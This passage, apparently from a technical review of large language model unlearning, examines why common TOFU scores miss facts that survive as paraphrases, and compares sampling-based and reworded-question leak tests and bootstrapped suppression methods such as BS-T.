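Suppression spreads from one question to another, but usually too weakly to change the answer, so some of the spread is visible in probabilities but not in error rates. Using computer science, medical and retracted papers, Paul and colleagues found that gradient difference raised the model's loss on the half of the questions it had not trained on by 4 to 20 per cent as much as on the half it had. In a separate test with 50 open-ended questions about the same kind of claims, the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answer rose from 1.39 to 2.59.

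### Spreading to paraphrases and to everything else

A different fact about the same person may share as many parameters with the forgotten sentence as a paraphrase does. Raising the similarity between wordings therefore doesn't help if it also raises their similarity to related facts.

Wu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on paragraphs that combined all the facts about a person, then unlearning only some of those facts with GA. The adjusted area for the family facts was 0.50 for Llama 2 and 0.47 for Gemma 2, so the retained facts disappeared as fast as the forgotten ones. When each fact had its own sentence within the paragraph, the areas rose to 0.61 and 0.57. Only the way the training text joined the facts differed between the two cases, which suggests that the model tends to forget together what it learned in the same sentence.

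Yu and colleagues' models show a similar trade-off. When GA cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusals by 14.9, it also changed the average log-likelihood of the TOFU answers, which should have stayed the same, by about 2.5. In the run where refusals fell by only 2.9, that log-likelihood changed by about 0.7.

In some of Paul and colleagues' runs, unlearning half of the questions also lowered accuracy on the other half. NPO with a retain term cut Llama 3 8B's accuracy on medical claims from 72 to 27 per cent on the questions used for unlearning, and from 56 to 15 per cent on the rest. But the model's MMLU score also dropped from 65 to 47 per cent, even though it answered the retained questions better than before, so the retain term protected the data it covered but not general knowledge outside it.

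In another run, using gradient difference to unlearn retracted papers from OLMo lowered accuracy on the untrained half from 88 to 55 per cent. The MMLU score fell only about 3 points this time, but accuracy on claims from papers cited by the retracted ones, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 87 to 68 per cent.

How widely a claim appears in the training data may matter too. Paul and colleagues compared papers whose claims produced errors in both halves with papers whose claims produced errors only in the unlearned half. The first group had the lower median citation count in nine of twelve comparisons. Paul and colleagues suggest that the model stores a little-cited claim in few places, which unlearning can disturb all at once, and a well-known claim in many. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that extra wordings make a fact harder to remove. But the model already got 11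 per cent of the questions in the second half wrong before unlearning, and it probably knew obscure papers less well, so some of the apparent spread may be errors it already made.

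## Why do common unlearning scores miss surviving paraphrases?

Most unlearning scores compare the model with one stored sentence or one rewording of it. A fact can be worded in many ways, so such a score can fall sharply while the model still states the fact when asked. TOFU's three standard scores for a forgotten answer are answer probability, ROUGE-L and the truth ratio. Li and colleagues report all three beside individual replies, on scales where a lower number should mean more thorough forgetting.

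| Question | Method | Reply | Probability | ROUGE-L | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language | None | The stored answer | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language | NPO | "She mainly writes in English" | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| A book by Xin Lee Williams | NPO | Names "The Village That Vanished", the stored title | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Languages of Aysha Al-Hashim's books | NPO | Arabic, French and Spanish, all in the stored answer | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
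| Jobs of Takashi Nakamura's parents | GA | "always", repeated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three NPO replies keep facts from the stored answer, and their scores are low. The gibberish in the last row has the best scores in the table. (It is unclear which model wrote the replies about Williams and Al-Hashim. Li and colleagues attribute the same sentences to Llama 3.1 8B in one appendix and to Llama 3.2 1B in another.)

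### Scores tied to the stored wording

Maini and colleagues define answer probability as the probability of the stored answer $a$ to the question $q$, adjusted for the number of tokens $|a|$:

$$P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}.$$

This score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so 0.06 means a typical token of the stored sentence has a probability of about 6 per cent. In the first section's fifteen-token example, where only the opening token became unlikely, the score would still be 0.70, so NPO must have suppressed many words of the sentence about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, perhaps including "English".

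The score leaves out the probability of "She mainly writes in English", so it can fall, and look like progress, while that probability rises.

ROUGE-L compares words. It takes the model's greedy reply $\hat a$ and finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the reply and the stored answer, with gaps allowed. Maini and colleagues use the recall version, which divides the length of that sequence by the length of the stored answer in words:

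$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{\text{LCS}(a, \hat a)}{\text{words in } a}.$$

The reply about Hsiao Yun-Hwa shares "writes", "in" and "English" with the stored answer. Li and colleagues print that answer in two slightly different wordings, and the longer one has fifteen words, so the reply scores 3/15, or 0.20. A false reply that copies the longer wording but changes the language to Mandarin matches fourteen of the fifteen words and scores 0.93.

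Real replies to the question about Williams showed a similar pattern. Weighted gradient ascent produced a sentence that copied most of the stored wording but invented the title "The Village That Withered". That reply scores 0.55 by the formula, while the NPO reply, which has the correct title, scores 0.36.

Even a model that was never trained on TOFU's fictional authors scores above zero on ROUGE-L, because its replies repeat names and phrases from the question. Maini and colleagues measured an average ROUGE-L of 0.36 for Llama 2 7B before it had seen any TOFU data. A reply that scores 0.20 or 0.36 therefore looks like it came from a model that was never trained on the fact.

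Much of the problem comes from the length of the stored answers. In *OpenUnlearning*, a software library and benchmark for unlearning, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) note that MUSE's questions usually have answers of one word or a few, while TOFU's answers are full sentences, in which shared phrasing can affect the score more than shared content. If the stored answer were just "English", the NPO reply would have a recall of 1.

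### Why the truth ratio can still mislead

Maini and colleagues knew that one answer has many wordings, and that fine-tuning inflates the probability of the wording it uses. They designed the truth ratio to get around this. GPT-4 wrote one paraphrase $\tilde a$ of each stored answer and five false versions in the same format. In the Carmen Montenegro example from the first section, a false version replaces Historical Fiction with Romance. The ratio divides the average probability of the false versions by the probability of the paraphrase, all adjusted for length:

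$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}.$$

A model that knows the fact has an $R$ well below 1. Li and colleagues report $\max(0, 1-R)$ instead, so their scores of 0.63 and 0.34 for Hsiao Yun-Hwa correspond to an $R$ of 0.37 before unlearning and 0.66 after.

The truth ratio handles the simplest form of squeezing correctly. In the earlier example with "typically" and "mainly", the probability of the paraphrase that names English rose from 0.285 to 0.677, and the probabilities of the false answers in the same wording rose in the same proportion. The ratio would therefore not change, as it should when a fact survives. It can still be wrong in several ways.

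Adjusting for length makes a strong preference look weak. Suppose the paraphrase and a false version have fifteen tokens each and differ only in the language they name, and the model gives "English" a hundred times the probability of the alternative. The fifteenth root of 100 is only 1.36, so $R$ is 0.74 and the reported score is 0.26. That is lower than the 0.34 in the table, yet this model would choose "English" over the alternative 99 times in 100. If the answers had three tokens each, the same preference would give a score of 0.78.

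The same arithmetic works backwards for the Hsiao Yun-Hwa example. If all the versions had fifteen tokens and the false ones were equally likely, the correct paraphrase was about three million times as likely as a false version before unlearning and about 500 times as likely afterwards. Even after that drop, the model would almost always produce the correct paraphrase rather than one of the false versions.

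The truth ratio also depends on a single paraphrase. The paraphrase for Carmen Montenegro starts with her name, as the stored answer does, while replies after NPO often start with "She" or "Most of his novels". Sentences with the same opening words probably share more parameters, so unlearning may suppress the test paraphrase more easily than the wording the model now uses. The truth ratio would then indicate forgetting that does not extend to the model's actual replies.

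Replacing $R$ with $\max(0, 1-R)$ creates another problem, because every $R$ above 1 becomes 0. A model with no preference between true and false versions gets the same score as one that has learned to favour the false ones. Two of the NPO replies that Li and colleagues print, about Wei-Jun Chen's childhood and the setting of Rajeev Majumdar's novels, have a truth ratio of exactly 0.00. Both answers are easy to guess, but the ratios would also be 0.00 if the answers were hard to guess.

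No fixed value of the truth ratio means "forgotten", since the retrained model may also favour some true answers. Maini and colleagues therefore used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distributions of the ratio over the forget set in the unlearned and retrained models, instead of averaging it. They call the test's p-value forget quality, and a high value means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models.

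The test is sensitive, giving a p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-19}$ when it compared Llama 2 7B trained with and without the 10 per cent forget set. When Maini and colleagues unlearned 1 per cent of the authors from Llama 2 7B, none of their four baseline methods reached a p-value above 0.01. The test is much stricter than requiring a low average, but it compares distributions rather than individual questions. A model that kept one author's facts and lost another's could pass if its overall distribution of ratios matched that of a model trained without the forget set.

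### Perfect scores for gibberish

All three scores can reach their minimum even if the reply is not a sentence. This happens after GA because the repeated "always" shares no words with the stored answer and every sensible answer has a probability near zero. Llama 3.1 8B, which collapsed in the same way after GA, also scored 0.00 on all three for the question about the Acropolis.

TOFU also measures model utility, which easily catches a collapse this complete. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and general knowledge. It is close to zero if any of those scores is, so GA's model would fail. But a model that writes gibberish only when asked about forgotten authors would pass. Dorna and colleagues partly addressed this by running a gibberish classifier on replies to forget-set questions and adding the result to the utility score.

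### Four scores combined

Dorna and colleagues also replaced the single scores with a four-part memorization score, which Li and colleagues use for their main comparison on TOFU.

Extraction strength measures how much of the stored answer one must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If the model needs the first $k$ of $|y|$ tokens, the score is $1 - k/|y|$. Exact memorization supplies the stored answer one token at a time and counts the share of positions at which the model's most likely next token is the stored one. Paraphrased probability is the probability of one reworded answer. The truth ratio appears in a different form, as the paraphrase's share of the probability that it and a false version have between them:

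$$\frac{p(\text{paraphrase})}{p(\text{paraphrase}) + p(\text{false version})}.$$

In this form, 0.5 means no preference. The figures for Hsiao Yun-Hwa would convert to 0.73 before unlearning and 0.60 after, a smaller drop than the one from 0.63 to 0.34.

The combined score subtracts each part from 1 and takes the harmonic mean, so a higher number means more forgetting:

$$\text{Mem} = \text{HM}(1-\text{ES},\; 1-\text{EM},\; 1-\text{Para. Prob.},\; 1-\text{Truth Ratio}).$$

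Extraction strength improves on answer probability because it stays high when training has suppressed only the opening word of an answer. For a twenty-token answer, it would stay at 0.95, since supplying that word would let the model finish the sentence. But extraction strength and exact memorization both measure recall of the stored wording. Once "She" becomes more likely than "Hsiao" at the first position, exact memorization counts that position as forgotten, although both words can lead to the same fact. The other two parts use a single paraphrase, so they have the weaknesses already described.

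In Li and colleagues' results for the 10 per cent task, NPO's combined score almost exactly matched that of the retrained models. NPO scored 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57 on the three Llama models, and the retrained models scored 0.58, 0.57 and 0.57. Yet their LLM judge rated NPO's answers considerably closer to the stored ones than the retrained model's were. The two experiments may have used different NPO settings, but a matching combined score doesn't guarantee that the replies match too.

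A score above the retrained model's is not better either. The table shows three of the eight methods that Dorna and colleagues tested on Llama 3.2 1B. Their privacy score measures how closely the unlearned model resembles the retrained one when an outsider tries to detect which data it was trained on.

| Model | Memorization score | Privacy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
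| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 |

Gradient difference pushed the model far past the behaviour of one that had never seen the data. If the other three parts were perfect, a score of 0.97 would require an average truth ratio of 0.11 or less, unless Dorna and colleagues rescaled the parts first. The model would then strongly favour false answers over true ones. This agrees with the true-or-false results of Paul and colleagues, where gradient difference seemed to teach the opposite answer. Under the same assumptions, a model that produced gibberish and had no preference between true and false answers would score 0.80.

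The ranking of methods depends on whether the overall score includes privacy. Gradient difference came last of the eight methods when the score combined memorization, utility and privacy, but first when privacy was left out. Li and colleagues leave privacy out of their overall score, so their ranking penalizes forgetting more than the retrained model does only when that lowers utility.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. For the same model and the same task, the retrained reference scored 0.31 in Dorna and colleagues' work and 0.58 in Li and colleagues'. Dorna and colleagues reworded the test questions, which may explain some of the difference.

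### Testing the scores themselves

Dorna and colleagues chose the four parts after testing twelve scores on 60 models. They trained 30 of the models on the facts about the forget-set authors and 30 without those facts. To make the test harder, they trained ten models in the first group on paraphrased answers and ten on biographies instead of question-answer pairs. In the second group, they trained ten on false answers to the same questions and ten on biographies of celebrities. A score's faithfulness is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model from the first group above a randomly chosen model from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

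They then took roughly 400 unlearned models and kept those that were still useful and looked unlearned according to the score being tested. They disturbed these models in two ways, separately rounding the weights to 4-bit precision and training for one epoch on the forgotten answers. A score is robust if rounding does not bring the knowledge back, and if the unlearned model does not recover it faster than a retrained model learns it.

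| Score | Faithfulness | Robustness to rounding | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Answer probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

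Extraction strength was the best score overall, and the truth ratio was the most faithful. Paraphrased probability was the least faithful of the twelve, although it seems the natural way to detect the squeezing effect. This is probably because a model trained on false answers in a similar style also gives the paraphrase a high probability, since most of the words are the same. The truth ratio cancels the effect of the shared wording by dividing by the probability of false versions in the same wording.

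These results are weak evidence about whether a score can detect a paraphrase that survives unlearning. The faithfulness test used models that had learned the facts in the ordinary way or not at all. None had learned a sentence and then been trained to suppress it, which is when the probabilities of the stored wording and its paraphrase diverge. The ten models that learned paraphrased answers are the nearest equivalent, but they make up a third of the models that had learned the facts, and no training had lowered the probability of their stored wordings.

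The ranking may not carry over to other models either. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) ran a similar test of 13 scores on LLaVA 1.5 7B, which takes images as well as text. BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a reply shares with the reference, did best overall, and ROUGE-L came second.

### The LLM judge and its contradictory scale

A reader would notice at once that "She mainly writes in English" answers the question. Li and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge thousands of replies on similarity and naturalness, each on a scale from 0 to 5. For similarity, they gave the judge the question, the stored answer and the model's reply, and told it to compare the meaning and ignore the wording. For naturalness, they gave it only the reply and asked whether it was fluent. Together, the two scores should catch both failures, since an NPO paraphrase would score high on similarity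 and GA's "always" would score low on naturalness.

The naturalness prompt leaves out the question, so a fluent reply about something else can get full marks. The similarity rating covers the whole sentence, so the English reply might lose some points for dropping the part about a global audience, even though it still names the language. Neither rating compares the reply with a retrained model's reply unless one also runs the judge on that model.

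The wording of the similarity prompt has a worse problem. It describes the scale as "0=fail, 5=success, higher is better", then defines 0 as a completely different meaning and 5 as an identical one. In unlearning, an identical meaning is a failure. The naturalness prompt has no such conflict, because a fluent reply is a success in unlearning too.

The paper's versions do not resolve the contradiction in the judge prompt. In the earlier version, the main text describes the ratings as running from failure to success in unlearning. It reports higher similarity scores for Li and colleagues' methods than for the baselines, and interprets these as replies that moved further from the stored answers. The revised version suggests GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.6 as alternative judges but still prints the contradictory prompt. In the comparison of NPO with the retrained model, the paper's text treats a higher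 score as a closer match, the opposite of the interpretation in the slides. The meaning of the reported gain therefore depends on how the judge's ratings were processed before they were charted.

| How the judge and the chart used the scale | Meaning of a higher score | Li and colleagues' methods against the baselines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for identical meaning, plotted unchanged | Closer to the stored answer | Forget less |
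| 5 for identical meaning, reversed before plotting | Further from the stored answer | Forget more |
| 5 for successful unlearning, plotted unchanged | Further from the stored answer | Forget more |
| Different readings for different replies | Nothing definite | Unknown |

The comparison between NPO and the retrained model holds up better because the original model provides a reference point. Its most likely answers must be close in meaning to the stored ones, since it had just learned them, so their scores show which end of the scale means a close match. NPO's answers scored near the original model's, and the retrained model's scored further away, so the finding stands as long as the judge interpreted the prompt the same way throughout.

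The replies that Li and colleagues print support their interpretation of how the methods compare. After unlearning with one of their methods, the model outputs a Taiwanese dialect as the language Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in and an unrelated title for Xin Lee Williams's book, whereas after several baselines it still outputs "English" and "The Village That Vanished". But the replies cover four questions that Li and colleagues selected, and for one of them their methods still produce the answer that Aysha Al-Hashim's books exist in many languages.

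The gains that Li and colleagues report on the combined score, MUSE and WMDP do not involve the judge, so the contradiction doesn't affect them. But those tests use stored wordings, a single paraphrase, word overlap or multiple-choice questions, and the similarity rating was the only measure in the comparison that could register any paraphrase. Running the judge on the stored answers themselves would show which end of its scale meant "similar". If it rated them near 5, higher ratings meant greater similarity, and the chart would support the claimed gain only if Li and colleagues had reversed the numbers before plotting them.

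## Which tests bring the surviving knowledge out?

Common scores use one reply, or one or two fixed sentences. Stricter tests either collect many replies to the same question or change the question. The squeezing effect moves probability among the possible answers to one prompt, so the way to look for it is to collect many replies to that prompt. Changing the question tests whether suppression has spread to a prompt not used in training.

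### Why the most likely reply is not enough

Suppose that after unlearning, a model opens its answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language with "I", as in "I don't know", with probability 0.4. It opens with "She", "Her" or "The" with probability 0.2 each, and all three lead to a sentence that names English. Greedy decoding returns the refusal every time, although the answers that name English have a combined probability of 0.6.

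Most chat systems sample their replies, and a user can ask again. If each reply reveals the fact with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ replies reveals it is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.05$, fifty replies reveal the fact at least once with probability 0.92. One reply is enough to expose a home address.

### Putting a limit on the leak

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed testing unlearned models this way. They sample $n$ replies to a question, score each one for leakage, and calculate an upper limit on the probability that the next reply leaks. When the score is a plain yes or no and $S$ of the replies leak, the limit is

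$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S+1,\; n-S),$$

where $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution and $\alpha$ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong. If no reply leaks, this simplifies to $1-\alpha^{1/n}$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a hundred clean replies show only that the leak probability is below about 3 per cent. A model right at that limit would still reveal the fact to someone who asked fifty times with probability 0.78. With 1,024 clean replies the limit falls to 0.3 per cent.

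They applied the limit to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and counted a reply as a leak if it contained the keyword of the right answer. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten, but for 38 per cent of the questions the upper limit on the probability of a leak was above 10 per cent. The true probabilities may be lower than these limits. Some keywords could also be lucky guesses, and checking for that would require a model trained without the books.

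On TOFU, Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,024 replies to a single question from Phi-1.5 models. Some pairs of methods had the same greedy ROUGE-L score but very different spreads of scores across the samples. For gradient ascent and GradDiff, the average over samples matched the greedy score, and the extra risk came from the spread. Scholten and colleagues therefore suggest adding twice the standard deviation to the mean.

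Since ROUGE-L counts a reworded fact as only a small leak, their TOFU results are a poor test of the squeezing effect.

### Leak@k

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure the most revealing of $k$ replies. If $S_j$ is the leakage score of the $j$-th reply, their measure is

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\right].$$

For a yes-or-no score this equals $1-(1-p)^k$ for each question, averaged over the questions. Drawing exactly $k$ replies would give a noisy estimate, so they draw 200 and average over every possible choice of $k$ among them. If $c$ of the $n = 200$ replies leak, the estimate is

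$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

When they repeated the whole procedure 25 times, the standard deviation was 0.001 for one reply and 0.007 for 128.

For TOFU, a classifier scores each reply by checking whether it implies the stored answer. It handles changed wording better than ROUGE-L. A reply that wrongly gave Carmen Montenegro's genre as fantasy scored 0.8 on ROUGE-L and 0 on the classifier. The results below are for Llama 3.2 1B with a forget set of 10 per cent. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that gives forgetting priority over retention.

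| Model | 1 reply | 8 replies | 32 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.791 | 0.886 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.570 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.629 | 0.745 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.508 | 0.622 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.307 | 0.437 | 0.552 |

The retrained model was never trained on the forgotten authors, yet within 128 replies it gave the right answer at least once for 62 per cent of the questions. Many TOFU questions need only a yes or no, and others are easy to guess. A high leak@128 alone is therefore not evidence of failed unlearning. The relevant measure is the distance from the retrained model, which for NPO is 0.04 with one reply and 0.12 with 128.

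The leftover probability is also uneven across questions. If NPO's model had a leak probability of 0.206 on every question, eight replies to each question would reveal 84 per cent of the facts. The measured figure is 48 per cent, so the model must reveal some facts often and others almost never.

Greedy decoding hides this unevenness. With it, NPO's model leaked on 19 per cent of the questions. Sampling lowered the average leak probability on those questions from 100 to 62.4 per cent and raised it on the rest from 0 to 10.7 per cent, so the overall average rose only to 20.5 per cent. The retrained model's average doubled, from 8.3 to 16.8 per cent, because sampling gives guesses more chances. The two models' averages were therefore closer under sampling than under greedy decoding. The extra leakage from NPO's model shows up when someone asks the same question many times.

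In one of MUSE's news questions, the answer to forget was the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, £45.50. Two of 500 sampled replies contained it. In those replies the first digit had a probability of only 0.18 after the pound sign, but the next digit had 0.64 and the final zero 0.86. The rest of the answer became likely once the model had written the unlikely first digit, as it would if training had mainly suppressed the start. At a leak rate of 2 in 500, the probability that at least one of 128 replies reveals the price is about 0.4.

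The amount of leakage a test finds depends heavily on the sampling settings. Temperature rescales the logits before softmax, and top-p restricts the choice to the most likely tokens that together hold a share $p$ of the probability. With top-p at 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed almost constant however many replies Reisizadeh and colleagues drew, even at temperature 1, because the model had few alternatives. With top-p at 1, leakage rose with the number of replies even at temperature 0.2. A company could hide much of the leftover probability with a narrow setting, but anyone with the weights could change the setting.

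Results on the other benchmarks need more caution. On the news questions, the leak score for NPO with 128 replies was 0.94, almost the same as the original model's 0.97. However, in the examples that Reisizadeh and colleagues print, the retrained model's most revealing replies also contain the correct bus route, number of job cuts and amount of stolen data.

On WMDP's biology questions, accuracy for RMU rose with the number of samples. This is weak evidence of surviving knowledge, because a model choosing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in eight attempts 90 per cent of the time. Replies written without the options are better evidence, and an LLM judge also found more leakage in these as the number of samples grew. Repeated sampling finds nothing in a collapsed model such as NPO's, whose accuracy stayed at 26 per cent for every $k$ and whose free replies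 were gibberish.

### Asking the question differently

*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict test based on reworded questions. Three small language models reword each forget-set question, and the unlearned model answers every version twice, once alone and once after three random question-answer pairs from the retain set, which encourage it to keep answering. An LLM judge marks each reply right or wrong, and if any reply is right, the test counts the fact as not forgotten.

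The judge answers only yes or no, which leaves less room for confusion than a scale from 0 to 5. Six people checked 360 of its verdicts and were unanimous on 96.7 per cent, and the judge agreed closely with them. Replacing the judge with a newer model changed the results by at most one point.

To use the test on facts that a model had learned in pre-training, Singh and colleagues wrote Less Prominent Facts (LPF), a set of 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain. The questions to forget cover five historical topics, including the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and have short answers such as names and dates. Taking the worst case over 15 rewordings of each question, instead of asking it once, raised the original Llama 3.2 3B model's accuracy by 31 points, to 76 per cent. Among the unlearned models, the largest rise was 43 points, for RMU.

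Because the original model's accuracy rises too, the increase overstates the error in earlier scores. It is fairer to compare how much of the original model's accuracy remains under each test. Singh and colleagues also ran their test on RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people, using Phi-3 Mini, ten people and nine rewordings per question. The same judge scored both tests below. The gradient ascent run used a low learning rate because a higher one destroyed the model.

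| Model | Right on RWKU's own questions | Right in the worst case | Share of original, own questions | Share of original, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 79% | – | – |
| Gradient ascent | 41% | 69% | 66% | 87% |
| DPO | 28% | 42% | 46% | 53% |
| NPO | 24% | 50% | 40% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 22% | 0% | 28% |

When tested with single questions, NPO appears to have removed 60 per cent of what the model could answer. In the worst case, the figure is 36 per cent. GradDiff also looks perfect on single questions but not in the worst case. The order of the methods hardly changes, though NPO falls behind DPO.

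Most of the effect comes from the rewordings. On LPF, the original model reached 71 per cent with rewordings alone, 72 per cent with retained questions in front of the rewordings, and 76 per cent with both sets of prompts together. Turning questions into fill-in-the-blank sentences, or adding the first letters of the answer as a hint, raised the worst case by at most one point for any method.

Taking the worst of about 30 prompts has the same weakness as taking the worst of 128 replies. A model with a 2 per cent chance of guessing right on each prompt would count as knowing the fact 45 per cent of the time, if the guesses were independent. But a model tends to repeat the same wrong guess, and most of LPF's names and dates are hard to guess. Some are easier, such as the answer to a question about which battle ended Tang expansion into Central Asia, the Battle of Talas, which is also the name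 of the topic. Nobody can measure how much guessing contributes, because there is no model retrained without the pre-training facts to compare against.

A leak under a reworded question also doesn't prove that the fact was safe under the original one. If a refusal is only slightly more likely than the fact, a small change in the prompt can reverse their order, exposing a leak that sampling the original question would also have found. Sampling many replies to the original question as well would separate the two causes. If the fact were unlikely there but likely under the rewordings, that would mean suppression had not spread. In *A Fully Probabilistic Perspective on Large Language Model Unlearning*, Cheng, Huang and Wang (2025) sampled several replies to each of several questions with similar meanings. They found more leakage than earlier evaluations had, but a combined figure can't show which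 of the two causes produced it.

### Several steps, and other languages

A question can also reach the fact indirectly. Asif and Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, tested three transformations of the question on TOFU, with a 5 per cent forget set and Llama 2 7B Chat. One rewords the question, another requires two or three steps of reasoning to reach the same fact, and the third asks in a second language and requests the answer in English. The table gives the forget-quality scores, where higher means more forgetting. OFMU, their own method, alternates between forgetting steps and steps that restore the retained knowledge.

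| Method | Reworded | Several steps | Second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| RMU | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GradDiff | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| SimNPO | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| NPO | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| OFMU | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Every method scores lower on the multi-step questions than on the reworded ones, and slightly lower still in a second language. The drops are small, and for most methods they are not much larger than the reported variation between runs. NPO's score drops the most.

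We can't tell from these numbers how much forgetting the harder questions undo, because the table has no scores for the original questions. The main results for the same model and forget set can't fill that gap, because they almost certainly use a different measure. They list a forget quality of 0.09 for NPO and about $2 \times 10^{-119}$ for gradient ascent, which look like the p-values that TOFU normally uses. If the scores for the harder questions were on that scale, those questions would have made gradient ascent's forgetting enormously better. Another table, for randomly drawn forget sets, has scores from 0.25 to 0.41, close to those for reworded questions. If it uses the same measure as the harder tests, rewording made little difference.

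A model that reasons in several steps may also work out a forgotten fact from related facts it was meant to keep, in which case a right answer does not show that the forgotten sentence survived.

*μ²-Bench* (2026) has a cleaner way to grade answers in other languages. Each reference answer states a single concrete fact about a person. The judge must accept any answer that gives the same fact, even if it is paraphrased or in another script or language, and reject all others. The benchmark reports the drop in correct answers separately for languages used in unlearning and languages held out of it, which directly measures whether forgetting carries over from one language to another.

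### Adding up every answer that states the fact

None of these tests fully measures the squeezing effect. Even sampling answers to one question repeatedly shows only that some probability remains. That probability might have moved to a paraphrase during unlearning, or it might belong to a stored sentence that training had not completely suppressed.

The most direct test would add up the probability of every answer that states the fact. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) gives nearly this as its definition of success. For any question $x$, the total

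$$T(x) = \sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

must stay below a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of all answers that reveal the fact. For a guess as easy as "English", the total in a retrained model is a better target.

$\mathcal{Y}$ contains too many answers to list, but the share of sampled replies that state the fact estimates their total probability, provided the temperature is 1 and there is no top-p limit. With 200 replies per question and a true total of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.03 for one question and much smaller for an average over 400 questions. The probability of the stored sentence can be computed directly, and subtracting it from the estimated total gives the approximate probability of all the other wordings.

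Repeating this before, during and after unlearning would distinguish three outcomes.

| What unlearning did | Stored wording | Other wordings of the fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved probability to paraphrases | Falls | Rise | Falls less than the stored wording |
| Moved it to refusals or false answers | Falls | Hardly change | Falls by about as much as the stored wording |
| Suppressed the paraphrases too | Falls | Fall | Falls more than the stored wording |

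The earlier example with "typically" and "mainly" is a case of the first outcome.

No published study appears to have run the whole test. The one-reply column in the leak@k table comes closest, because leak@1 with a yes-or-no score is the total probability averaged over questions. It was 0.288 in the original model, 0.206 after NPO and 0.169 in the retrained model. NPO removed about two thirds of the difference between the original and retrained models, and GradDiff removed about a quarter. The total would not have changed if paraphrases had gained all the probability that the stored answers lost.

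Two things weaken that reading. The classifier compares a reply with the whole stored sentence, so it may reject "She mainly writes in English" for leaving out the global audience, although this is the sort of reply that the squeezing effect should produce. The original model also passed on only 34 per cent of the questions under greedy decoding, even though it had trained on the stored answers, so either it had learned most of them poorly or the classifier rejects many correct replies.

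The column also doesn't separate the stored wording from other wordings, and it covers only the finished models. Li and colleagues followed likely answers throughout training, but their curves don't give a total.

Combining the two experiments would take little extra computation. Reisizadeh and colleagues generated their 80,000 TOFU replies for a model in ten minutes and scored them in another thirty. Computing the probability of each stored sentence takes one more pass through the model per question.

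## Does suppressing the model's own alternative answers stop the shift?

If unlearning moves probability to answers that already had high probability, an obvious remedy is to suppress those answers too. Li and colleagues propose two methods for this. BS-T suppresses likely tokens, and BS-S suppresses whole likely answers. They call the model's most confident predictions its beliefs, and they call the approach bootstrapping because the model supplies part of its own forget set. Both methods match or beat NPO on most of their tests, usually by a small margin. However, the mathematics of a single training step suggests that BS-T is closer to a weakened form of gradient ascent (GA) than its description implies.

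### BS-T: suppressing likely tokens

At each position of the stored answer, BS-T takes the $k$ tokens that the model currently finds most likely and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Call the result $q$. BS-T then mixes $q$ with $e_y$, the one-hot vector for the stored token:

$$t = (1-\lambda)\,e_y + \lambda\, q.$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much of the mixture comes from the model's own predictions. (It is unrelated to the retain weight in gradient difference.) The loss is the log-probability of each token, weighted by the token's share of the mixture and added up over the answer:

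$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\sum_i \sum_j t^i_j \log \pi_\theta(j \mid x, y^{<i})\right].$$

Training minimizes this, so it pushes down the probability of every token in the mixture. Each step treats $q$ as a constant, and the next step recomputes it from the updated model.

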